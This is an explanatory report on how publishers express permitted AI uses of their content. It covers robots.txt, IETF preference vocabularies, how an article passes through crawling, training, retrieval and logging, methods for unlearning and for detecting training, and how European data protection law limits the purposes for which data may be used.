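# Encoding permitted purposes for AI data use in machine-readable form

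## What a machine-readable purpose is, and when it means something

A machine-readable purpose is a statement of what others may do with a piece of data, written in a form that software can act on. Publishers attach such statements to web pages, research archives attach them to genetic data, and advertising companies send them with records of what a visitor has agreed to. Any such statement can be called a purpose signal.

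A newspaper may want readers to find its articles through search engines, but not want AI companies to train models on them or AI systems to summarize them in answers that make a visit to the site unnecessary. It can easily write this down, but each company reads only the formats it has chosen, and those formats divide up the possible uses in different ways.

The newspaper needs two controls for Google. The first is a setting in Search Console, Google's tool for site owners, that keeps a site out of AI Overviews and AI Mode, the AI-written answers in Google Search. According to Google's help page *Search generative AI control*, the setting does not affect ordinary search ranking. It does not stop training either, so the page refers owners to a second control, Google-Extended, a name that a site can list in robots.txt, its public file of instructions for crawlers (programs that collect pages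 automatically). According to Google's June 2026 announcement, *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*, the first trial of the Search Console setting is limited to some site owners in the UK.

Other AI companies have their own crawler names, so the newspaper must write rules for each. In October 2026 Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic backed a single shared line for refusing training, but none of them had yet begun to honour it. Cooper (2026) notes in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* that the shared line has no counterpart for search, so a site still cannot use it to allow search while refusing training.

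### Access and use

Most of these controls live in robots.txt, which Martijn Koster devised in 1994 and which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that standardizes internet protocols, made a formal standard in 2022. The file consists of groups. A group opens with one or more lines naming crawlers, followed by rules for them:

```
User-agent: ExampleBot
Disallow: /
Allow: /press/
```

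The operator of a crawler picks its name, here ExampleBot. Each rule gives the beginning of an address on the site. A single slash matches every page, so the second line bans the crawler from the whole site, and the third makes an exception for one folder. Both rules match /press/launch.html, but the crawler must follow the longer, more specific one, so it may fetch that page. Only the ban matches /news/election.html, so the crawler may not fetch it. When an allowing rule and a forbidding rule are equally specific, the allowing rule applies.

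A crawler follows the group marked with an asterisk, if there is one, only when no group names that crawler. A publisher who bans all crawlers under the asterisk and then adds an empty group for ExampleBot therefore opens the whole site to ExampleBot.

The rules above concern access, which means fetching the data, and do not cover use, which is what somebody does with the data afterwards. *Robots Exclusion Protocol* (Koster, Illyes and colleagues), the text of the standard, defines a rule as a line that sets how a crawler may access addresses. It says that crawlers are "requested to honor" the rules, which are "not a form of access authorization". A server with a robots.txt file still sends its pages to any program that requests them, and keeping programs out takes a password or a block on the server. Southern (2026), in *Google's Illyes*, reported that Google restated in an October 2026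 video that robots.txt covers crawling and not what happens to the content.

Once a crawler is allowed to fetch a page, the company running it can use that page for many purposes. If the company uses the same crawler for its search engine and its model training, a publisher must allow both or block both. Publishers get around this by using the crawler's name to stand for a purpose. That works if the company runs a separate crawler for each purpose, or if it agrees to honour a name that stands for a use, as Google does with Google-Extended.

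Even then, the file covers only one server, and a partner site that republishes the same article has its own file. It also doesn't apply retroactively. *Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP* (Illyes and Thomson, 2025) proposed a new kind of robots.txt line for use, separate from the rules for fetching. Under this draft, a crawler applies the version of the file that is current when it fetches a page, and a later change takes effect only once the crawler fetches the page again. A line the newspaper adds today would therefore not apply to a copy of its archive that a company gathered in earlier years.

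### Preference, reservation, licence, contract, consent

A "no" in a file can carry very different weight depending on what kind of statement it is.

A preference expresses what somebody would like. Whoever receives it "has a choice whether to follow" it, according to *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), the draft that an IETF working group is developing.

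A reservation of rights has legal force because a statute provides for it. EU copyright law permits people to run automated analysis on works they can lawfully access, unless the rights holder has reserved that use.

A licence grants a permission that copyright law would otherwise withhold, usually on conditions. In an earlier proposal, *Short Usage Strings for AI*, Thomson (2025) said the short codes were meant to help software sort content quickly, not to replace copyright licensing.

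A contract binds the parties who agreed to it and can override whatever is marked in a file. In Keller and Thomson's example, a file is marked with a refusal but its owner has separately agreed to the use. The agreement probably prevails, unless its terms provide otherwise. A contract can also remove the option to refuse. Tobitt (2026), in *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out*, reported that new deals with Google leave publishers unable to opt out of AI indexing.

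In data protection law, consent comes from the person the data describe, who can withdraw it. That person may have no rights in the article or database that contains the data. A newspaper can license the text of an interview but cannot consent for the person interviewed.

The same line of code stating a preference can create legal obligations in one country but not in another. Keller and Thomson intend their vocabulary for both kinds of country, and a reader cannot tell from the line alone which case applies.

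### Vocabulary, attachment and declaring party

Whatever its legal weight, a signal depends on a vocabulary, a means of attachment and a party to declare it, and a weakness in any of these can undermine it.

The vocabulary is the fixed list of purposes that a signal can name, with their definitions. The IETF draft has three: AI training, AI use and search. A publisher who wants something no entry matches exactly, such as "you may quote one sentence with a link", has to choose the nearest entry or state no preference.

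The attachment ties the signal to the data. Robots.txt does this for whole sites and folders. A server can also send the signal in an HTTP header, a line of information that accompanies each page it delivers. Both methods reach only recipients who fetch the data from that server. Metadata inside a photograph or document travels with every copy, but as Illyes and Thomson note, each file format needs its own method, and plain text has no standard place for metadata. They also describe registries, databases that link a preference to an identifier for the work. Recipients who check the registry could then find the preference even as copies spread.

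The declaring party is whoever makes the statement, who need not be the author or the rights holder. Keller and Thomson caution that a preference in robots.txt implies only that it came from a server. Suppose a freelance photographer sells a picture to the newspaper and refuses AI training in the picture's metadata, but the newspaper's robots.txt allows it. Under their draft, the refusal takes precedence unless the recipient has a better way to settle the conflict. Ordinary robots.txt rules, by contrast, resolve ties in favour of access. But the photographer's refusal has an effect only if the recipient reads that kind of metadata.

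### What can happen to an article

Training runs examples through a model and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The article's effect is spread across those numbers, and deleting the stored text afterwards does not undo it. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a smaller, more specific dataset. A company might fine-tune a general model on the newspaper's archive so that it writes in the paper's style.

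Search indexing builds a catalogue that connects words and topics with pages, so that a search engine can rank the pages and link to them. Retrieval happens later, when someone asks a question and the system looks up documents that seem relevant, often in such a catalogue. In grounding, the system then gives the text of those documents to a generative model along with the question, so that the model bases its answer on them. None of these steps changes the model's parameters, and the system can leave a document out of later answers.

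Grounding may use a different index from search. In Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Bing On Search Indexing vs. Grounding Indexing* (2026), Microsoft engineers say search indexing helps people decide what to read, whereas grounding "commits to an answer".

Summarization means generating a shorter text that conveys what a document contains, and it can replace reading the document. It is a result that can be produced in several ways. Grounding often produces a summary, but a grounded answer may use only a date from the document. A reader can also get a summary without retrieval by pasting the document into a chatbot and asking for one.

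The newspaper's wish therefore mixes a product ("search"), an operation on a model ("training") and a restriction on output ("no summaries"). These overlap, since a search engine may train its own ranking models on the pages it lists. A literal ban on training would then conflict with the request to appear in search. A vocabulary that includes both terms has to specify which one applies where they overlap.

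### Four tests

A purpose is **definable** if two careful readers, shown the same use, classify it alike. "No AI" is not definable, because one reader will take it to forbid a search engine from ranking the newspaper's articles with a neural network, or a browser from translating them, while another will think it obvious that the newspaper meant neither. The IETF group ran into this problem in September 2025, when it asked for final comments on its drafts and several participants raised fundamental objections. In IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025), the group accepted that AI is "a technique, not a purpose", and that refusing it resembles refusing the programming language Python, so it turned to what the processing is for.

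Two purposes are **separable** if a system can honour a yes to one and a no to the other. Google-Extended does not separate training future Gemini models from grounding in the Gemini app, because one switch governs both. A publisher therefore has no way to tell Google that Gemini may cite and link to its articles but not train on them (Sasson, 2026, *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*). This is a product decision rather than a technical necessity, as Microsoft has announced separate settings for the two. Other purposes are harder to separate. According to Google's help page, a site that opts out of AI answers may still contribute to Search as a whole, for example by helping Google's systems understand the language of queries and pages.

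A purpose is **checkable** if someone other than the user of the data can tell whether the data was used for it. Fetching is fairly easy to check because the newspaper's server logs requests. Use in AI answers can also be checked, since anyone can ask the question and look for the article in the reply, though a reworded passage with no link may be hard to trace. Training is not checkable, because it happens inside the company. If a model recites an article word for word, that is strong evidence it was trained on the article, but failure to recite it proves nothing. The server log does not help, because a signal about use does not restrict fetching. As Sasson notes, a training crawler that respects the shared opt-out still requests the page. The IETF group will not address this problem, because its charter, which appears in IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref) Internet Drafts*, puts auditing of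 AI training out of scope.

A purpose is **consequential** to signal if something happens when the recipient ignores it. The consequence may be a breach of contract, a regulator's fine, or the newspaper blocking the crawler, although a block does not protect pages already taken. A refusal to allow training is not consequential if the company receiving it has promised nothing and the country's law gives the refusal no effect. A promise helps somewhat. *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* calls OpenAI's support for the shared line a "voluntary effort", and Cooper notes that most of the largest American and European model companies have committed, under a voluntary EU code of practice, to respect machine-readable preferences.

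The setting for AI answers in Google Search has stronger regulatory backing in the UK. PPC Land reported that by June 2026 the country's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, had imposed a binding requirement on Google to offer such an opt-out.

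## One news article inside an AI search service

Suppose the newspaper publishes a 1,000-word article. That is about 1,300 tokens, the words and parts of words that a language model processes. A company that runs both a search engine and an AI model then fetches the page. No company has published a full account of what happens next, but much about Google's systems is public because the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) described them in its ruling on remedies in the government's antitrust case. Several open projects have also published how they prepare training data.

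The article can pass through twelve steps. The last column of the table shows whether a company can honour a refusal at one step while the neighbouring steps continue.

| Step | What the company copies or makes | What persists | Can a "no" apply to this step alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crawl | The page as the server sends it | A dated copy | No. Without the page, every later step lacks the article |
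| Deduplication and filtering | A cleaned text | One version, perhaps another site's | Yes. The same filters can drop refused pages from a training set |
| Storage | Text, address and crawl date | The copy, until the company deletes it | Only if the copy carries a label for each permitted use |
| Search index | Words, topics and address | An index entry | Yes, but the article then drops out of search and of answers that use the same index |
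| Embeddings | Lists of numbers that represent meaning | The lists, which the company can delete | Yes, though search by meaning then misses the article |
| Training of ranking models | The article with queries, ratings and clicks | Changed parameters in the ranker | Yes. A ranker can rank pages it did not train on |
| Pretraining | The article's tokens | Changed parameters in a general model | Yes, until the run starts |
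| Fine-tuning and distillation | Selected examples, or text that another model wrote | Changed parameters in a further model | Yes for the article, rarely for text derived from it |
| Retrieval | Passages, as input to the model | Nothing in the model | Yes, if the company builds a switch separate from search |
| Summary | A new text with the article's content | The answer, in the reader's conversation and in the log | Yes, by limiting what the model may write |
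| Logging | Question, passages, answer, feedback | The log, for as long as the company keeps it | Partly. The company can leave out the passages, but the answer remains |
| Reuse of logs for training | Selected exchanges | Changed parameters | Yes, if the log records the refusal |

### From the website to the store

Most of what a crawler collects never reaches a training run. *FLUX* (2026), a recipe for cleaning web data, started with 425 billion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A language filter removed 81% of them, and 8.84% of the original tokens remained after all the filters. An article in a language the developers want is more likely to be kept, since a little under half of the text that passed the language filter remained at the end.

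Many of these filters are crude rules about length, symbols and common words, but some developers now also filter with language models. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), a report on a mid-sized language model, describes fine-tuning versions of the open model Qwen to remove advertisements and navigation bars line by line. In such a pipeline, a language model processes the article before it enters any training set, so a literal ban on "AI use" would already cover this step.

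Deduplication can separate the article from the newspaper's refusal. For *Olmo 3* (2025), an open model, the developers filtered 252.6 billion crawled documents down to 38.7 billion, then removed duplicates, which left 9.7 billion. They grouped near-identical texts and kept the one with the latest crawl date from each group. If a partner site republishes the article a week later, the surviving copy may be the partner's. A filter that checks refusals by web address would then check the partner's robots.txt and keep the article if that file contains no refusal.

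In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) measured how much New York Times text remains in training data after sites that block AI crawlers are excluded. They started with FineWeb-Edu, a large training corpus from the web, and dropped every page whose site blocked AI crawlers as of January 2025, which removed 8% of the tokens. The share of documents that had a run of 50 consecutive units of text in common with pages from nytimes.com fell only from 0.354% to 0.267%. Manual inspection suggested that many of the remaining matches were republished articles.

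A company can also apply a new refusal to copies it already holds. The developers of *Apertus* (2025), an open model built to comply with opt-outs, checked which sites block AI crawlers and removed those sites' pages from every crawl since 2013. This goes further than Illyes and Thomson's draft, under which a change takes effect only at the next fetch.

Search and AI training can use the same stored copy of a page. The court described Docjoins, a Google repository of public web documents that the company's crawler, Googlebot, has visited in the last few months. Google draws the pretraining corpus for its Gemini models from Docjoins. One Googlebot visit can therefore supply both Search and Gemini, and separating the two uses requires a label on the copy and a filter where Google selects the training corpus. Both are routine to build, but nobody outside the company can see whether the filter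 is there.

### Index, embeddings and ranking

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a passage, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It lets a search engine match a question with an article that shares none of its words. Computing an embedding doesn't change the model, and the company can delete the list along with the article.

Ranking is harder to separate from training. Google trained its ranking model RankEmbed on search logs and on human raters' scores for search results. According to the court, the training data include the query and the pages returned for it. If people search for the election and the newspaper's article is among the results, the article can become part of a training example, and training on that example changes the ranker's parameters. Search companies have told the IETF group that search needs this kind of training.

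No single article is necessary for it, though. Google trained RankEmbed on a hundredth of the data it had used for earlier ranking models and got better results. According to a U.S. Department of Justice trial exhibit, Google has also been using shorter and shorter windows of data for its machine-learning models, such as 90 or 60 days. A search engine could leave the newspaper's examples out of training and still rank the newspaper's articles, as it does with any article published after the last training run.

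The purposes merge more fully when the ranker is a language model. Developers can have a language model rank a handful of documents for a question. *Can LLM Annotations Replace User Clicks for Learning to Rank?* (2025) notes that this is expensive in a large search engine, and instead uses the language model to judge how relevant documents are, then trains a cheaper conventional ranker on those judgments. In *Scaling Search Relevance*, Apple reports doing something similar for its App Store. In a worldwide test, the new ranker raised the conversion rate (roughly, how often a search leads to a download) by 0.24%.

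A publisher who allows search but refuses AI has not clearly said whether a search service may use a language model to score an article. The model takes in the article the same way whether it produces a score or a written answer, so a vocabulary can distinguish the two uses by output but not by technique.

Google also uses signals from RankEmbed in FastSearch, the retrieval system it built to ground its chatbot, Gemini. FastSearch returns fewer documents than Search, more quickly but at lower quality. Refusing AI answers can keep the article out of them, but those answers still benefit from any improvement the article made to RankEmbed.

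### Into a model's parameters

In pretraining, the model predicts each token of the article from the tokens before it, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make the real next token more likely. JoyAI-LLM Flash was pretrained on 20.7 trillion tokens. If the article appeared once in a corpus of that size, it would make up about one part in 16 billion.

The article's share is so small that a developer loses little by leaving it out. Fan and colleagues trained small models (1.5 billion parameters) from scratch on 100 billion tokens each. The average score over ten benchmarks of general knowledge and reasoning was 42.5 for the model trained with the opted-out sites and 42.8 for the one trained without them. When they also removed 1,158 news publishers, the score was 42.6. Models trained without medical publishers, however, did worse on biomedical questions. Much larger models may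 absorb more from each article, so the result could change with scale. The current result suggests that developers lose little by honouring a news publisher's refusal, which also gives them less reason to buy a licence.

After pretraining, developers adapt the general model to particular products. Google's Search team fine-tunes Gemini to write AI Overviews, using a model named MAGIT that it trained on "Search data". The court noted that the plaintiffs never explained what kind of search data this was or how much of it Google used.

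A general model can also be used in ways that nobody had decided on when its developer collected the data. Perplexity, an AI search company, doesn't pretrain its own models but builds on models from companies such as Meta and DeepSeek. If the newspaper bans Perplexity's crawler, the ban doesn't affect articles already used to train those models. A signal that allowed training for search but not for chatbots would have the same weakness, because the same model can serve both products. To work, the signal would have to bind everyone who later builds on the model.

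Distillation, or training one model on another's output, takes the article further from its source. Suppose a search service retrieves the article, as the newspaper allows, and has a model write ten questions and answers about it. The company then trains a smaller model on them. These examples contain the article's facts but not its web address or the refusal that went with it. Synthetic text of this general sort is now common in training data, and it is one of the four main sources of JoyAI-LLM Flash's pretraining data.

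Model owners can trace distillation by watermarking their model's output, which means giving the text a faint statistical pattern. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) reports that fine-tuning another model on watermarked text leaves a detectable trace even when only 5% of the training text carries the watermark, with a probability below 1 in 100,000 that the result is chance. This doesn't help the newspaper, because the watermark belongs to the company whose model rewrote the article.

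### The article in one answer

When a user asks a question, the service puts the text of the retrieved documents into the model's context, the material from which the model generates its answer. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) found fewer than ten distinct web addresses in 80% of the answers from AI search engines. If the context consists of ten articles of equal length, the newspaper's article makes up a tenth of it, about 1.6 billion times its share of the training corpus. The true figure varies because many systems pass on only selected passages, but no plausible adjustment would make the two shares comparable.

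Once the company deletes the article from its index, later answers cannot draw on it, except for whatever the model retained from training. Deletion does not change the summaries that readers have already received.

A publisher can also refuse only summaries, because each passage enters the context with a known source. The company can instruct the system to link to the article without restating it. Compliance is harder to verify, since grounding does more than supply text to quote. A Google document in the trial record describes grounding as a way for a model to check its own facts, and an article used only for that leaves no visible mark on the answer.

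The service then logs the exchange. Google's search log, Glue, records the query, the user's location and type of device, the results on the page, and what the user clicked or hovered over. Chatbots keep comparable records. *Behavioral Canaries* (Chen, Yuan and Kairouz, 2026) describes an entry as the retrieved document, the question, the answer and the user's feedback, such as a thumbs-up.

Developers use such entries for reinforcement learning, a kind of fine-tuning that makes highly rated responses more likely. Chen and colleagues call a system compliant if it trains on the question, answer and feedback but drops the document. That may not be enough for the newspaper, because training on an answer that summarizes the article still passes on the article's content. To prevent this, the log would have to record which refusals applied to the sources behind each answer.

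Large providers say that, by default, they do not train general models on exchanges involving customers' documents, particularly for business customers. Google's witnesses testified that the company does not pretrain Gemini on search clicks and queries because it decided that the benefits did not outweigh the drawbacks. Both policies separate logs from training, but companies can change them.

### Taking the article out again

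The company can remove the article from a search index by deleting the stored copy, the index entry and the embeddings. It can be certain of removing the article from a trained model only by retraining the model without it. The court heard that retraining takes weeks or months. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that pretraining OpenAI's GPT-4.5 cost around $200 million, and that newer training methods could reach the same performance with $20 million of pretraining. It also estimates that all of OpenAI's final training runs in 2024 cost about $500 million, so retraining for every complaint is not feasible.

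The cost per article falls if the company holds removal requests until it trains its next model. If one $200 million training run covers a million removals, each costs $200. If the company was going to train a new model anyway, the only extra cost is filtering the corpus. Until then, the old model, still influenced by the article, stays in use.

A company has to find the article before it can remove it. Data lineage is the record of where data came from, what happened to it and where it went. Provenance, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) defines it, also covers who created the data, under what authority and with what rights attached. The work argues that, for a model trained on a web crawl, whether the developer obtained the content lawfully matters more than a list of web addresses. The provenance record should also include the purpose signal and the date the crawler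 read it.

Training pipelines usually lose this information. The developer converts the text into tokens and packs them end to end into blocks of fixed length, for example 4,096 tokens. The newspaper's article then fills a third of a block, perhaps between a recipe and a forum thread, and nothing marks where it begins.

*OriginBlame* (Xue, 2026) presents a tool that keeps the connection by storing, for each record in a dataset, a fingerprint of the text and links to the source, authors and licence. A second index lists how many tokens each document contributed, so a developer can work out where that document sits in the packed data. When an author withdraws, a query returns the exact records to remove.

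Xue tested the tool on 219,555 Wikipedia pages. Without record-level tracking, a developer who deleted whole datasets to satisfy an author would remove up to 101 times as much text as necessary, compared with 1.3 times with tracking. The tracking slowed processing by 1.3% to 4.0% in one common data tool and by 2.1% to 19.0% in another. The tool preserves only authorship that the source already states, and cannot recover authorship for datasets that developers assembled without it.

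Machine unlearning takes the records that such a query returns and aims to remove their influence from a finished model. Exact unlearning should produce a model indistinguishable from one trained without those records. One early method divides the training data into shards, so that removing a record requires retraining on only one of them. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey, considers even partial retraining too computationally demanding for models with billions or trillions of parameters.

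Approximate methods instead adjust the finished model until it no longer reproduces the targeted content. *FAME* (2025), a paper on testing such methods, cites an earlier finding that they can be more than 100,000 times cheaper than retraining. At that ratio, each removal from a model that cost $200 million to train would cost about $2,000. Precise records help here too. In Xue's tests on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, unlearning an author's actual records damaged the model's other abilities less than unlearning a random set of the same size.

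Methods that need less computation offer a weaker guarantee. *Position* (2026), which discusses how researchers use the term "machine unlearning", distinguishes a model that does not reveal a text from one equivalent to a model never trained on it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) examines how the first kind can start revealing the text again when developers train it further on harmless text, which they do routinely. A newspaper that asks for removal therefore needs to know which of the two the company is promising.

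### Detecting training from outside

Membership inference means using a model's behaviour to judge whether a particular text was in its training data. Most tests of it are hard to interpret because the texts known to be in the training data differ in age or topic from those known to be outside it. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem with a controlled experiment on OLMo 2 1B, an open model with one billion parameters.

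They assembled 7,814 pairs of documents, matched for source, length and difficulty, and chose one document from each pair at random. They then reran a late stage of the model's official training, 50 billion tokens long, replacing some of the original data with the chosen documents. They compared the result with the developer's own run of that stage, which was identical except for the replaced data. For documents that were new to the model and inserted once, training raised the probability the model gave to each token by about 2% on average. In 85% of pairs, the probability rose more for the inserted document than for its partner.

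That average is clear, but it is little help in judging any one document. When Banaei and colleagues set their threshold to falsely flag 1% of the documents left out of the training data, it caught only 3.8% of those included. If one document in 500 had been in the training data, more than 99% of flagged documents would be false alarms. These results relied on a comparison model that no outsider would have. Without one, the methods performed only slightly better than guessing.

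A collection is much easier to test than a single article. Thirteen matched pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting the training. The number rose to 14 when the comparison model had trained on the same data in a different order, and to 87 when the only comparison was the published model from before the final stage. A newspaper has thousands of articles, so these numbers look encouraging, but it would still need similar articles that were certainly not in the training data and a comparison model close to the commercial one.

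Without such controls, the test can mislead. In the experiment, the model also assigned higher probability to scientific papers that were never inserted, because it had trained on similar papers. This indirect gain was larger than the effect of inserting a paper. A newspaper could easily mistake the effect of training on a rival's coverage for evidence that a company had trained on the newspaper's own articles.

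Repetition makes a text easier to detect. At the same 1% false-alarm rate, Banaei and colleagues detected 6% of papers inserted once, 14% of those inserted twice, 41% at four copies and 79% at eight. Each group with repeated copies contained only about 100 pairs. An article that many sites republish is therefore easier to detect, unless deduplication removes the copies. Later training weakens the trace. Documents inserted early in the training stage kept at most 21% of their peak effect by its end, but 89% of the average effect remained after the model was fine-tuned for chat. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) reports that fine-tuning data are easier to detect than pretraining data, and that detection has had limited success against pretrained models.

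Publishers can improve their chances of detecting training by marking their text before publication. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) proposes hiding short sequences in a document and later querying models for a response that only training on it would produce. Over 36,000 trials, detection remained good even when the developer had paraphrased the entire text. There was a more than 0.86 chance that a model trained on the marked text would score higher than one that was not, where 0.5 is guessing.

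Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, mark training data with passages about a person or thing that does not exist, then ask the trained model about it. Filters are less likely to remove these passages because they read like normal text, and the test works through an ordinary question-and-answer interface. But a newspaper can hardly print invented facts in its news pages, and neither method works for articles it has already published.

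Chen and colleagues adapted the idea to the reuse of logs. Their auditor uploads documents containing a rare marker and gives positive feedback to answers with an odd stylistic feature, such as a particular string of emojis. If the company trains on the documents and feedback, the model becomes slightly more likely to produce the feature when the marker appears again. For each of two datasets, they trained 100 models, half with the documents and half without. At a 10% false alarm rate, the test caught 67% of the models trained with the documents for one dataset and 60% for the other. The marked exchanges made up 1% of the training data, so in practice an auditor would need to contribute hundreds or thousands of rated conversations that survive the company's filtering. The test also requires access to the model's token probabilities, which not every provider offers.

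Retrieval is far more visible, at least when the service cites its sources. In *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared the pages in each model's search log with the pages it cited, using 13,929 answers that search-enabled models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity gave in March and April 2025. Perplexity's models typically visited ten pages and cited five. Google's Gemini gave no clickable citation in 92% of its answers. Those products have changed since, but the gap arises from choices any provider can make.

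The logs can be incomplete too. OpenAI's models appeared to cite nearly every page they visited, but 7% of their citations pointed to pages missing from the log, and Strauss and colleagues suspect that the company discloses only part of what its models retrieve. They recommend that every service publish a standard record of which pages it retrieved and which it cited. Until then, the newspaper can check its own server log for visits at the time of a question, but this works only if the service fetches the page live rather than answering from a stored copy.

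## Purpose limitation in European data protection law

Suppose the newspaper's election article quotes a shopkeeper and gives her name and street. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, treats these details as personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. The shopkeeper is the data subject. An AI company that copies the article and decides how to use it is a controller, and it has duties to her regardless of what the newspaper's robots.txt file allows.

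A purpose signal comes from whoever supplies the data. Under the GDPR's rule of purpose limitation, the controller must state its own purpose before it collects any data, and then keep to it.

### Stating a purpose

Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR allows controllers to collect personal data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and bars them from processing the data further in a way that is incompatible with those purposes. According to AI guidance from CNIL, the French data protection authority, a purpose is specified if the controller defined it when the project began, explicit if people can know and understand it, and legitimate if it fits the organisation's tasks.

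The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which applies the UK's version of the GDPR, adds in its *Generative AI second call for evidence* that a purpose is legitimate only if it does not breach other laws, such as those on intellectual property or contract. On that view, a developer who ignores a binding copyright reservation could also breach data protection law.

Other duties depend on the purpose. A controller may hold only the data it needs for the purpose, must delete them when the purpose no longer requires them, and must tell people what the purpose is. If the purpose is vague, nobody can judge whether the controller has met these duties.

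In a 2013 opinion, the Article 29 Working Party, the group of national authorities that preceded the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), criticised vague purposes that are common in privacy policies. The law firm Hunton lists them as improving the user's experience, marketing, IT security and future research. "Marketing" could mean posting a catalogue to a customer or selling the customer's profile to hundreds of advertisers, and someone who accepts the catalogue may well refuse the sale. Another law firm's blog, WSGR Data Advisor (2013), advised companies to break general purposes down into sub-purposes.

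The GDPR has no fixed list of purposes. Each controller writes its own in prose, so two companies can describe the same operation in different words, and software cannot compare the descriptions.

### Reusing data for a new purpose

Controllers often find new uses for data they already hold. The Article 29 Working Party (2013) described purpose limitation as a balance between predictability for people and some flexibility for organisations. Article 6(4) of the GDPR now sets out how to strike that balance. Unless the people concerned have consented to the new use or a statute permits it, the controller must check that the new purpose is compatible with the original one, taking five factors into account.

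Suppose a newspaper collected readers' comments to publish them under its articles. It now wants to use them to train a filter that catches abusive comments. An AI company has also offered to buy the comments to pretrain a general model.

- **Link between the purposes.** Filtering abuse is part of running a comment section, so the link is close. Pretraining a general model has little to do with publishing comments.
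- **Context of collection.** This includes the relationship between the people and the controller. Readers know that newspapers moderate comments, but few would expect a company they have never dealt with to receive theirs.
- **Nature of the data.** Comments on an election reveal political opinions, which the GDPR protects more strictly, along with data on health, religion and a few other subjects. This weighs against both uses.
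- **Consequences for the people.** A faulty filter hides a comment. A general model might repeat a reader's words to strangers, or generate something false about that reader.
- **Safeguards.** The newspaper can remove names before it trains the filter and keep the data on its own servers. After a sale, the readers depend on the buyer's precautions.

The GDPR does not weight these factors, and a controller may consider others. The filter would probably pass but the sale would probably fail, so the newspaper would have to get its readers' consent before selling.

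CNIL's *AI system development* (2026) applies the same five factors to training data. A seller who collected data for another purpose must pass this test before handing them over, and the buyer must check that the dataset is not manifestly unlawful.

The compatibility test has less bearing on web scraping, because a company that scrapes public pages is collecting data for a new purpose and has no earlier one to compare. The test becomes relevant if the company later trains a second model on the same dataset. According to the ICO, the key factor is then what people could reasonably expect when the processing of their data began. A developer with no direct relationship to them can inform them through publicity campaigns, or reduce the harm by anonymising the data.

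Article 5 presumes that further use of data for scientific research is compatible with the original purpose if the controller applies suitable safeguards. CNIL will often accept that a university's training dataset serves research. A private company without public funding generally has to meet five criteria to qualify, including that others can reproduce or transfer its results, which would be difficult for a developer that keeps its methods secret.

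### How regulators divide AI work into purposes

In September 2024 the Irish data protection authority asked the EDPB how the GDPR applies to AI models. The EDPB answered in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which distinguishes between a development phase, which runs from collecting the data to the end of training, and a deployment phase, which covers every later use of the model. Under the opinion, regulators should decide case by case whether the two phases have different purposes, as the stages within each phase may form one processing activity or several.

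The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) considers developing a generative model and building an application on it to be different purposes, even if one company does both. Collecting a store of scraped data can be another separate purpose. The ICO reasons that a developer who merges these purposes cannot show which data each one needs or whether people would expect each use.

CNIL first considers whether the developer already knows how the system will be used. In one of its examples, an organisation photographs trains with passengers on board to collect training data for a system that measures crowding. Because the planned use is clear from the start, it also determines the purpose of development. CNIL still treats development and deployment as separate operations, and the organisation must work out the legal basis, the information it gives people and the retention period for each.

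All three regulators therefore examine development and deployment separately, but only the ICO explicitly says they have different purposes. The regulators also differ on how to treat a model whose later uses are unknown.

| | EDPB | ICO | CNIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do development and deployment have separate purposes? | Depends on the case | Yes | A known use can supply the purpose of both, but each needs its own assessment |
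| What must a developer state if later uses are unknown? | The type of model, its expected functions and any known context, such as a plan to sell it | The kinds of deployment it could lead to and the functions it will have | The type of system and a list of the capabilities the developer can reasonably foresee |

In its examples of how to word a purpose, CNIL accepts the development of a large language model able to answer questions, generate text such as emails and computer code, translate, summarize, correct and classify text, and analyse feelings. It rejects "development of a generative AI model" because it omits the model's capabilities, and "development and improvement of an AI system" because it omits both the system's type and its capabilities. The ICO also warns developers against relying on the purpose of "developing a generative AI model".

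The wording CNIL accepts is more informative than the wording it rejects, but it rules out little because the uses it lists cover most of what people do with a chatbot. People also cannot choose between those uses, for example by allowing translation but refusing summaries, because the developer trains one model for both.

### Can a general-purpose model have a purpose?

In December 2024, the ICO summarised the 46 responses to its consultation in *Purpose limitation in the generative AI lifecycle*. Developers and some law firms argued that the uses of a general model are too open-ended to state when training starts. Some civil society groups agreed that nobody could state an explicit and specific purpose at that point, but they saw this as a reason to doubt the training, not the purpose limitation rule.

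Some financial firms feared that a purpose fixed during development would limit how they could use a model they had bought. Technology trade bodies argued that development and deployment form a cycle, for example when a model keeps learning from its users, and that strictly separating the two could stifle innovation.

The ICO kept its position and said it would consider adding examples of sufficiently specific purposes to its guidance. It reported that 12 respondents, or 75%, agreed with its overall analysis, but 12 is 75% of the 16 who answered by survey, not of all 46 respondents. Most respondents thought fine-tuning was more likely than general training to meet the rule, because its purpose is more specific and it uses less data.

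CNIL replied to developers that the requirement "must be adapted to the context of AI, without, however, disappearing". A developer cannot foresee every application, but it knows what kind of system it is building and roughly what that system will be able to do. In its *Summary of contributions* (2024), CNIL conceded that fine-tuning complicates its division into two phases. It kept the division because building a model from scratch uses the most data and so poses the greatest risk to the people the data describe.

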